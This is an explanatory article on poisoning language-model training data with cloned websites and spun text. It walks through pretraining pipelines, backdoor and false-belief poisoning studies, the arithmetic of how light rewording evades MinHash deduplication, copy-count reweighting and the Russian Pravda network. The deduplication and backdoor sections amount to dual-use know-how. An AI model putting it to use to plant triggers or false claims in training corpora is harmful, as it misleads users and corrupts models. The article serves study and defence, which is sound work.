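# Poisoning Language Model Training Data with Cloned Websites and Spun Content

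## How web pages become training data, and what it means to poison them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that their developers collect from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, and can publish the same thing many times. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change what the finished model does. One cheap way to attempt this is to set up cloned sites, which largely duplicate the content or design of other sites, and fill them with spun content. Spun content is text that software has reworded to look new while saying the same thing. Whether this can work depends on how a model learns and on what happens to a page between publication and training.

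### Predicting the next token

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice the unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

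$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training uses existing text. At each position, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and computes a loss, $-\log P(\text{actual next token})$, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The software then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. Beam, the model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion weights.

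Given the opening "The capital of Australia is", a half-trained model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the training text continues with "Canberra", the loss is about 0.51. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is about 1.20, and the adjustment makes "Sydney" more probable next time. The formula doesn't take into account whether the continuation is true. If a corpus contained this opening a hundred times, followed by "Canberra" ninety times and "Sydney" ten times, the model would minimize its average loss on those sentences by assigning the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

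*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that in real text, most sequences of even three or four words are rare. This is why language models need very large corpora, and why the growth of the internet mattered so much to them. It also means that a model has to generalise from similar sentences, since it will seldom have been trained on the exact one it is given.

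### One page on its way into a model

Most companies disclose little about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish summaries of it, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the Dublin research group AIAL, covers 80 of these summaries and finds vague and incomplete information in them. For example, Anthropic (2026) writes in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Developers who publish their whole training recipe provide a better view. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives a count at nearly every step.

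Suppose someone publishes an article on a small news site. Before it can become training data, a crawler, a program that automatically visits and saves web pages, has to find it. Common Crawl is the largest public collection of pages gathered this way. Companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather possible training text, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. A site owner can turn either away with a line in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. The Olmo developers started from 104 Common Crawl releases, which run through the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents.

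The crawler saves the page's source code, including its menus and buttons. Extraction software removes these and keeps the running text, but some of what a human visitor sees doesn't come through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through a pipeline of this kind and found that automated advertisements never reached the extracted text, but readers' comments mostly did.

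Filtering comes next, and in *Olmo 3* it removes the most documents. The developers dropped pages from blocklisted addresses, then pages that were too short or too long, or had too many symbols, heavy repetition or common spam phrases. They also dropped everything not in English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of identical and nearly identical documents, then reduced it to 9.7 billion.

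In the last step, a small classifier scored each remaining document by its resemblance to material such as explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, and the developers drew more heavily on the documents with high scores. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty that went in, and they supply 76% of its 5.93 trillion tokens. When deduplication removes a page, its text may still be in the mix, in the copy that was kept. No step in this sequence checks an article's claims against another source. Graf and colleagues point out that the designers of such filters built them to remove low-quality text and did not have deliberate manipulation in mind.

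Developers differ in the order of these steps and in how strictly they apply them. Reflection AI began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, and first removed exact copies, which left 97 billion. The English web text among them came to 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced that to 47.0 trillion, filtering by rules to 14.9 trillion, and filtering with quality classifiers to 6.7 trillion. The company then deliberately repeated some of the remaining text, so a page that survives filtering can be used in training more than once. On average, Beam's training run passed over its English web text one and a half times, and over the highest-scoring text about twice.

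The model then learns to predict the next token across the entire corpus, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining Beam took nearly four weeks on 6,144 processors and covered 23.8 trillion tokens. Many developers add a shorter stage, midtraining, on more carefully chosen material; in *Olmo 3* it covers 100 billion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks.

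Our imaginary article is most likely to get into a model's training data at the pretraining stage. Companies often check their post-training data by hand, but pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to verify, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes.

### Through the weights or through a search

A page can also reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval, which involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, software fetches documents, often by searching the web, and adds them to the prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer.

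The system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before a conversation, illustrates the difference. A passage reproduced by Willison (2026) describes events of June 2026, after the model's training data ends, and adds that Claude knows about them "only from this notice". If Anthropic deleted the notice and the model could not search, it would have no information about those events. A page that the model fetches from the web works the same way.

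A web page can reach a model's answers much faster through retrieval than through training. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Fable 5 ends in January 2026. An article that first appeared in March 2026 cannot have affected that model's weights, however many copies of it existed. Through retrieval, the same article could appear in an answer as soon as a search index included it, or immediately if a user supplied the address.

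Poisoned search results are also easier to undo than poisoned training data. OpenAI uses a search crawler separate from GPTBot, its training crawler, and its search results adjust about 24 hours after a site changes its instructions to the search crawler. Blocking a training crawler does much less about pages already collected. Anthropic, for example, treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to exclude the site's future material. Once text has shaped a model's weights, no one can remove it by deleting a file, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch.

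If a site allows both OpenAI's training crawler and its search crawler, though, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as deliberately adding crafted samples to a training dataset to manipulate the model's behaviour, and distinguishes it from attacks that feed misleading inputs to a finished model. On this definition, a chatbot that fetches and repeats a false article has not been poisoned by it, even if the user sees the same sentence a poisoned model would have produced.

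Some poisoning is meant only to make a model worse in general, but the kinds that matter most for language models have a more specific purpose. One example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues built one by adding invented dialogues to a pretraining corpus. In each, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The trained model produced gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it produced gibberish at the same rate as a clean model, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

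Belief manipulation aims to make a model assert or favour a claim in everyday use. It needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues planted some dialogues that always favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and others that stated false facts. After post-training, one of their models answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave a made-up area for each state to match. Their test for success is fairly lenient, however, because a model can pass by giving the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, even if it doesn't generate the claim on its own in conversation.

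Evidence that backdoors are easy to plant is weak evidence that false claims are, though people often conflate the two attacks. An attacker planting a backdoor can invent a trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. But the corpus also contains encyclopedias and school geography pages that contradict a false claim about the size of Texas.

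Experimenters usually state the amount of poison as a poison rate, the fraction of training tokens or documents that are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1% of tokens. In a corpus the size of the one *Olmo 3* describes, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute to that corpus.

### Errors and spam

Models make false statements even without an attacker. Sadeddine and colleagues list causes including hallucination (fluent text with no basis in fact), poor reasoning, and misconceptions that are common among people. Many people mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and some have written it on web pages, so a chatbot repeating the mistake is not evidence of a poisoning campaign.

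Spam is a harder case because someone has mass-produced bad text. Most of it is meant to attract visitors or climb search rankings, and developers were filtering it out to improve quality well before they were thinking about poisoning. The Olmo developers used blocklists on web pages and discarded PDFs in which spam or search-optimisation keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. Political propaganda has a similar history. Graf and colleagues describe comment spam and networks of automated accounts that targeted human readers long before language models were widely used, and they argue that the same techniques can now influence models through their training data.

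Poisoning differs from pollution in the operator's intention, which is difficult to establish from outside. A group of sites such as the pro-Russian Pravda network could target human readers, search engines and language models at once. The intention makes no difference to training, because the same tokens produce the same adjustments to the weights whatever their publisher wanted. Proof that an operator meant to influence models would not show that it had succeeded, and a model could learn a false claim from spam whose author never thought about models.

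### The case for concern

The worry begins with how little an attacker needs. As Zhang and colleagues put it, anyone can "dump a billion tokens of arbitrary content on their website". The attacker that Graf and colleagues have in mind has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler will visit, but hopes to reach people by way of the models they will use later. For cloned sites and spun text, the argument has five premises:

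1. Operators publish many versions of the same claim.
2. Crawlers collect those pages, and enough of them get through filtering and deduplication to enter a pretraining corpus.
3. Repetition in the corpus makes the model more likely to state the claim.
4. The claim holds up against the contrary text that the corpus also contains.
5. The effect survives post-training and shows in the answers that users receive.

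The conclusion is that an operator with modest means can change what a widely used chatbot tells people, and that the change will last as long as the model does. It depends on all five premises, each of which is a matter of degree. The second premise involves several stages, and Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that planted text reaches a corpus by multiplying its chances of getting through each one. The first two premises are also hard to satisfy together, because identical copies are the cheapest way to repeat a claim but the easiest for deduplication to remove. This gives an operator a reason to reword them.

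The argument applies only to the model's weights. A false page that ranks well in search can appear in a chatbot's answer the day it is published, even if every premise after the first is wrong. So when a chatbot with web access repeats a claim from a cloned site, that alone is not evidence that anyone has poisoned the model.

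## Copied, near-duplicate and spun text, and what deduplication removes

How much an operator gains by rewording copies of a claim depends on how much of the text changes and how deduplication software measures similarity.

Versions of a text differ in how much of the source's wording they keep. An exact copy matches its source character for character. A near-duplicate shares most of the wording but has small changes, such as a different headline or an added footer. Classic spun text keeps the source's sentences in order and swaps some of the words for synonyms. A paraphrase puts the same content into new sentences. A translation shares almost no words with the source apart from names and numbers.

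| Form | Example | Five-word sequences shared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The city council approved the new bridge on Tuesday after a long debate. | 9 of 9 |
| Near-duplicate | NORTHFIELD – The city council approved the new bridge on Tuesday after a long debate. | 9 of 9 |
| Spun text | The city council sanctioned the new bridge on Tuesday following a lengthy debate. | 1 of 9 |
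| Paraphrase | Councillors argued for hours on Tuesday before voting to build the bridge. | 0 of 9 |
| Translation | Der Stadtrat genehmigte am Dienstag nach langer Debatte die neue Brücke. | 0 of 9 |

The last column counts runs of five consecutive words, the unit that several large pipelines use to compare documents. The spun sentence keeps ten of the source's thirteen words, and any reader would see where it came from. But it keeps only one five-word run ("the new bridge on Tuesday"), so by this measure it is almost as far from the source as the German translation is.

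Spun text differs from paraphrase more in how it is made than in how it reads. Spinning is automatic, and a language model can do it by writing a fluent paraphrase, so a spun page may now fall anywhere in the middle of the scale. A student with a thesaurus can also write text by hand that looks spun.

### Copies with an innocent explanation

News agencies such as the Associated Press sell one story to many newspapers, and hundreds may print it on the same day. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found such copies in a news corpus. One copy of a report about New York officials began with the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and another with "(AP)", but the rest was identical. A network of cloned sites that reprinted one article would look the same. The number of copies depends on how many papers subscribe to the agency, so it doesn't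 show how many reporters checked the story.

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, even commercially, if they credit the source and keep the same licence. A full mirror that meets these terms is lawful, though it is a cloned site by any textual test. It can still spread errors, because a mirror made in 2019 and never updated keeps the mistakes that Wikipedia's editors have since corrected.

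Press releases come closest to spinning. A company writes one hoping that others will copy it. Some outlets print it verbatim, some trim it, and some have a journalist reword it, so one interested party's claim appears on many domains in slightly different words. The main difference from a covert campaign is that readers can usually see who made the claim. But Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so deduplication software that deletes repeated passages may delete the attribution and leave the claim.

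Similar wording is good evidence that two pages have a common origin, but it doesn't reliably show why anyone published them. No similarity threshold would therefore separate Associated Press stories that many sites republish from articles copied across a propaganda network.

### How spinning developed

Spinning grew out of search-engine spam. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005) describes early machine-made pages from a handful of web servers in Germany. Software had assembled them from a large stock of grammatical German sentences, so each page was new as a whole even though all its sentences were reused.

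Synonym templates introduced variation within sentences. If twelve words in a 120-word paragraph are slots with three interchangeable options each, software can produce 3¹², or 531,441, different paragraphs from the template.

In *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, reportedly the most popular spinning tool of the time, which cost $77 a year. The program used a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms to turn any article into a template for generating reworded versions. Customers mostly posted these versions on other people's sites, each with a link to a page they were promoting, hoping search engines would rank that page higher. Some sellers offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5.

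To find out how common spinning was, the researchers crawled 797 wikis that spammers were targeting in December 2012. Of about 633,000 English pages with enough text to analyse, 36% were spun and another 32% were exact duplicates. The most widely spread family of spun versions of the same article had 716 pages on 228 domains, and roughly three quarters of the families went up within a day. These wikis were an extreme sample. On an article directory that tried to keep spam out, 7% of pages were spun. Search-optimisation forums advised against posting exact duplicates, but the large share of duplicates on the wikis suggests that many spammers posted text without rewording it.

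A spinning tool's fixed dictionary makes its output easier to detect. Zhang, Wang and Voelker spun a 482-word article at various settings and compared the versions. Measured by shared four-word sequences, the versions were 21% to 61% alike. Unrelated articles were 20% alike, so this measure could barely distinguish the most heavily spun versions from unrelated text. The researchers then compared only the words the tool would never change because its dictionary had no synonyms for them. By that measure, the versions were 75% to 98% alike and unrelated articles 28%. In a further test, this method matched all of 600 spun articles to their sources. It requires a copy of the tool's dictionary, but a copy can stay useful for months, as 94% of The Best Spinner's entries were the same after four and a half months.

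Spinning defeats plagiarism checkers for the same reason it defeats comparisons of word sequences. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, ran text through two commercial spinners, SpinBot and SpinnerChief. Turnitin, the most widely used checker, matched 98.7% of unaltered Wikipedia text. The match fell to 75% when SpinnerChief replaced about 13% of words at its default setting, and to 50% when it replaced 19% at a heavier setting. With SpinBot, the match fell to 30%.

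The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise spun text without seeing the source. These did better on SpinnerChief's heavier setting than on its lighter one, since more substitutions leave more traces. The best classifier was trained on text from SpinBot and scored 99.7% on that tool's output, but only 71.6% on text from SpinnerChief, which it had not seen in training. The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier had evidently learned patterns in SpinBot's output that only partly carried over to SpinnerChief's. People did worse, with average accuracies of 78% on SpinBot text and 66% on SpinnerChief text, even though they knew that some of the passages were spun.

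Some traces of spinning are obvious to any reader. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) gives an example in which a spinner might change "The cat is eating its food" to "The feline is savoring its meal". That reads tolerably well, but replacing the words of a technical term with synonyms destroys their joint meaning. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collects examples from published scientific papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "haze figuring" for cloud computing and "irregular timberland" for random forest, a standard statistical method.

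Spinning tools reuse the same vocabulary, so the same odd phrases appear in unrelated papers, and searching for those phrases is an effective way to find more spun papers. Cabanac and colleagues searched the literature for thirty such phrases and found the most matches in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. One of its articles, on nursing after heart-valve surgery, contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector, apparently taken from an electronics website.

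The researchers could not establish which tools had produced the phrases, but suspected rewriting software, text generators or machine translation. Software can spin an article by translating it into another language and back, which changes the structure of sentences as well as the words. In one control test, the researchers ran 50 abstracts from well-edited mathematics journals through a detector of machine-written text, and none scored above 0.9 out of 1. After Google Translate had turned them into Chinese and back, 20% did. Of 50 abstracts from a Chinese journal that Google Translate had translated into English, 36% scored above 0.9. The detector would therefore also flag honest authors who write in their own language and then use machine translation.

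Rewriting with a language model removes most of these traces. A model can reorder an article's points, merge its paragraphs and change its tone. It has no fixed dictionary for a defender to copy, and it is unlikely to produce phrases like "counterfeit consciousness". Some propaganda networks already rewrite news articles this way, and the detection rates above may not hold for such text. Any rewriting must still preserve the claim itself, usually with its names, numbers and dates. These are the closest equivalent to the words that The Best Spinner could not change.

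### How deduplication software finds copies

Deduplication software can easily find exact copies by computing a hash of each document, a short number that depends on every character in it, and treating documents with the same hash as duplicates. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* describes, this step alone reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. It does not remove a copy with even one extra comma, because that copy has a different hash.

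A set of 12.8 billion documents contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so most developers use a shortcut with several steps to find near-duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for each step used to build FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face made from 96 releases of Common Crawl.

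The software first splits each document into overlapping word sequences, also known as shingles or n-grams. FineWeb uses sequences of five words. "The city council approved the new bridge" contains three of them: "the city council approved the", "city council approved the new" and "council approved the new bridge". The likeness of two documents is then their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in either:

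$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 1 when the two sets of sequences are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Comparing full sets would be slow, so MinHash estimates the similarity from a short signature. A hash function gives every sequence a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence. The software applies the function to all the sequences in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Among all the sequences in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents have the same minimum exactly when that sequence occurs in both. The probability that their minimums match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, so each document has a signature of 112 numbers.

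The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, makes it unnecessary to compare every pair of signatures. The software divides each signature into $b$ groups of $r$ numbers and files the document under the contents of each group. FineWeb has 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If their similarity is $s$, the numbers in a given group all agree with probability $s^r$. The probability that no group agrees is $(1-s^r)^b$, so the probability of a match is

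$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With FineWeb's settings, this probability is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. An earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20. That gives almost the same probability at 0.75 but separates pairs above and below that similarity more sharply. FineWeb's developers decided that the extra precision was not worth the computing and storage.

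Finally, the software groups matching documents into clusters. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster and drops the rest.

### What a light rewrite does to the match

Suppose that someone replaces every tenth word of a long article. Each replaced word belongs to five sequences, so out of every ten sequences, five change and five survive. If the article has 1,000 sequences, the two versions share 500 of them and have 1,500 different ones between them. Their similarity is 500/1,500, or 1/3, and the probability of a match is

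$$1-\left(1-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{8}\right)^{14}\approx 0.002$$

The software would therefore match this pair about once in 500 attempts, although 90% of the words are the same. By contrast, adding a 25-word footer to a 500-word article leaves a similarity of 0.95, so a match is practically certain.

Honest editing can also cause deduplication software to miss copies. If a newspaper prints only the first 300 words of a 500-word agency story, every sentence in its version is copied, but the similarity between the two texts is about 0.6, and the software finds the match only one time in five.

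These odds are for a single pair, but an operator with a template produces many versions. In the twelve-slot paragraph above, two versions have the same option in about a third of the slots, which makes their similarity about 0.5 and their chance of matching about 5%. If a hundred versions are in the same crawl, each has 99 chances to match another, and because the software chains matches together, one match is enough to pull a page into the cluster. The chances are not independent, so it's hard to predict how many versions would survive, but the more an operator makes from one template, the easier they are to catch. Separate rewrites by a language model would share fewer sequences, so chaining would catch fewer of them.

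Whether MinHash catches spun text depends heavily on the length of the sequences it compares. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) used 13 words instead of five, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) used 13 tokens. If every tenth word is replaced, every run of 13 words contains at least one replacement, so the similarity drops to zero. *Blu-WERP* says MinHash catches lightly paraphrased text, but with sequences that long, the changes would have to be sparse or confined to one part of the document.

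Replacing words lowers the similarity score less when documents are compared by shorter sequences. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) compared five-character sequences. By a rough calculation, replacing every tenth word would leave a similarity of about 0.74, just below the paper's threshold of 0.8.

Deduplication methods that catch more copies usually also remove more unique documents by mistake. *LSHBloom* (2024) compared several methods on collections with different shares of duplicates. Two methods that found the most duplicates also flagged many documents that had none, especially where duplicates were rare. MinHash was among the most precise methods.

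Deduplication detects shared wording, so a corpus can pass through it and still contain the same claim hundreds of times. Developers adopted it to reduce computation and to stop models from reproducing their training data. To find reworded copies, they would have to compare what rewording tends to leave unchanged, such as names, figures, quotations and links. The clusters that deduplication finds are also useful evidence, but most pipelines discard them. A family of pages that appears on 200 unrelated domains within a day is worth inspecting before the software reduces it to one copy.

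### What early corpora contained

Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 how much repetition the simpler deduplication methods of the time had missed. One of the four datasets they examined was C4, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages that Google had used to train its T5 models. Although C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, one 61-word sentence still occurred 61,036 times. The sentence is about wedding design and contains the words "in the field of that make you more inspired", which look like a template with an empty slot.

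MinHash flagged 3.0% of the documents in C4 as near-duplicates and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles in which the same story often appeared on several sites. Most clusters in C4 contained two documents, but the largest contained 250,933. Software generated much of the near-duplicate text, which was identical from page to page except for the names of places or products.

The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4 and generated text from them without a prompt. In the output of the model trained on the original version, 1.9% of tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 0.2%. When prompted with the beginning of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original version reproduced the continuation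 exactly or very closely more than 40% of the time.

Alrashed and Orabona credit this study with making deduplication standard practice. Its figures describe C4 as it was then, and developers now remove duplicates far more thoroughly, so the sentence with 61,036 copies does not show how much repetition to expect in a current corpus.

### Within one crawl or across all of them

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so its releases overlap heavily. FineWeb's developers first removed near-duplicates across all 96 releases, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of this text did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

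The developers traced the problem to the older crawls. Deduplication had kept only a tenth of the text from one 2013 crawl, and that tenth was worse than what it had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Text that recurs in later crawls is often decent, and much of what occurs only once is junk. The developers therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

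As a result, a page that stays online can enter the corpus once for every release that includes it. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, notes that FineWeb still contains many duplicates for this reason. In such a corpus, an operator's page may be repeated because it stays online for years, even if the operator never clones or rewords it.

Other developers do remove duplicates across crawls. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the follow-up corpus for more than a thousand languages other than English, reports doing so within each language. The Olmo developers removed exact copies across all 104 releases. They then used MinHash to remove near-duplicates, such as articles on several domains that differed only in their headers or footers, which eliminated another 23% of documents. Finally, they searched the remaining documents for repeated passages of at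 least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), kept at least one occurrence of each and deleted others, which removed 14% of the text.

Even thorough deduplication can miss near-duplicates when developers split a corpus into portions, or shards, and search each one separately, as they often do to save memory. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a check for near-duplicates in several finished datasets. In a version of RefinedWeb that its developers had deduplicated in 16 shards, 45% of the documents were still removable. In the official version, which they believed had been deduplicated as a whole, the figure was 0%. The Olmo developers split their corpus into 32 shards for the MinHash step, so near-duplicates in different shards may have remained.

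Deduplication can also remove the original and keep an altered copy. If a cloned site copies a newspaper article and changes one figure, the two pages are near-duplicates, and the software keeps only one. The FineWeb developers kept a copy at random, and the Olmo developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. Neither rule favours the original, although a developer could write one that does.

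### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Semantic deduplication is meant to catch texts that MinHash misses because they cover the same subject in different words. *ManufactuBERT* describes applying one such method, SemDeDup, to a set of FineWeb pages about manufacturing. After MinHash had removed the near-duplicates, a small neural network converted each remaining document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that documents with similar meanings were close together. The software grouped the documents into clusters by their embeddings and, within each cluster, removed documents that were closer than a set distance to another document. The two methods together removed about 80% of the documents and left 4.5 million.

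In principle, this could catch a spun page or a paraphrase. But *ManufactuBERT* reports no test on deliberately reworded text, and its 80% figure includes what MinHash removed. The method also has to run every document through a neural network, which takes much more computation for billions of pages than for a few million. Closeness in meaning is also an imprecise way to identify copies. Two independent reports of the same event may be as close together as an article and its spun copy. A false claim and its correction use much the same words and may also be close together, so the software could keep the claim and discard the correction.

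Deduplication still misses plenty of reworded text. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that even aggressively deduplicated corpora retain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat each other's content.

### When copies earn a page more weight

Some developers use the number of copies as a sign of quality. They reason that people copy text they find useful, so a page with several copies is probably better than one with none. After removing the duplicates, they record how many there were and repeat some of the surviving pages during training. *FineWeb2* calls this rehydration.

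A 2024 scheme by Tang and colleagues, summarised in *FineWeb2*, repeated documents more often in training if they had more copies. A document with two to five copies appeared three times, and one with more than a thousand appeared ten times. This scheme would directly reward mass copying. FineWeb2's developers rejected it because they found that the most heavily copied pages were generally of lower quality. In most of the languages they checked, their quality filters removed the largest shares of pages from the groups with no copies and with the most copies. They grouped pages by number of copies, repeated the group with the lowest removal rate ten times, and gave no extra repetitions to groups with above-average removal rates. Models trained on the resulting data generally did better on benchmarks.

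*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a corpus of European Portuguese in which each page has an optional weight that rises with its number of near-duplicates. The developers capped the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. The cap would limit what an operator could gain from thousands of copies, but a few dozen might still increase a page's weight. The Olmo developers also regarded the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they discarded the count and repeated pages according to a classifier's score instead.

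Alrashed and Orabona combined existing collections of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text and kept only documents that appeared in at least two collections, on the theory that each collection's filters are an independent test of quality. For Arabic, this reduced 178 billion tokens to 54 billion, and a model trained on them scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single collection. The tests are not fully independent, however, because many of these collections draw on Common Crawl. The method also matches documents by their text, regardless of which site they come from. If one collection kept an article from one cloned site and a second collection kept it from another, the article would pass, so publishing the same text on many sites gives it more chances to be kept.

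These schemes can only count the copies that deduplication detects. If deduplication links ten versions of an article, they become one document, perhaps with extra weight. Otherwise, all ten stay in the corpus and look to the developers like ten independent sources.

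## Who runs the site networks, and what they are trying to influence

Russian influence operations and commercial operators run the best-documented networks of copied and reworded sites. The Russian operations publish propaganda on sites that pose as news outlets, encyclopedias or research institutes. The commercial operators publish rewritten news, mostly for advertising revenue. Web crawlers can collect the output of both, but that doesn't show that either is trying to influence language models. Researchers disagree about the aims of the best-known network.

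### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites that share technical infrastructure. Of these, 147 carry news for particular places in Russia and Ukraine, and the oldest date from 2013. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 Russian-language sites, most of them named after Ukrainian cities. In June 2023 they opened five more, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. The network's more common name comes from the addresses of those five sites, which contain the word "pravda", Russian for "truth".

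The investigators started from the French site and found the others through shared features, such as page layout, outgoing links and the small icon in the browser tab. None of the sites produces original journalism. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and official websites, and translates them where necessary. The translations can be poor. One French article copied from TASS calls Catherine Colonna, a former foreign minister, "The Column".

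The five western sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, or about 340 a day each. By early 2025 the group had grown to 97 sites, not counting the older portals for Russia and Ukraine, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Some were for languages such as Basque, and others covered NATO or Emmanuel Macron. Many had gained an English version, and the same English article often appeared on several of them. The researchers found that the sites for North Korea and Syria had identical front pages.

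The most quoted figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* takes it from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The same number appears in the American Sunlight Project's report, but there it is a yearly rate projected from a small sample taken in January and February 2025. The researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and scaled up. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, more than half of them on the Serbian-language site. Without that site, the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also left out the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, a rate of more than 600,000 a year, so the researchers think their estimate is too low.

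Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media, reports that the network has published more than 3.7 million items in its whole history. That figure comes from CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It is hard to reconcile with 3.6 million for 2024 alone, which would leave roughly 100,000 articles for all other years. The five western sites published more than that in the summer of 2023. The network has clearly published millions of pages, but the number of different texts must be much smaller, since so many pages are copies or translations of one another.

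Few people read the sites. In November 2023 the five western sites averaged 31,000 visits each, and the French one had 10,700. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' home pages, and half of them had eight subscribers or fewer.

The network reaches people indirectly through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counts 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If an editor copies a claim into Wikipedia along with the link, the claim enters a source that developers use heavily for training data. But nearly four fifths of the links are on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the most cited site is an old portal for news from Crimea. VIGINUM describes the older sites as fairly apolitical,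 with a lot of sports and local events, so many editors may have just wanted a source for local news. In a more suspicious case from December 2023, a user added two articles from the network's French site as sources on a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page appeared.

VIGINUM later identified TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, as central to creating and running the sites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*. TigerWeb's role doesn't by itself show who pays for the sites or what the client asked for.

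### CopyCop

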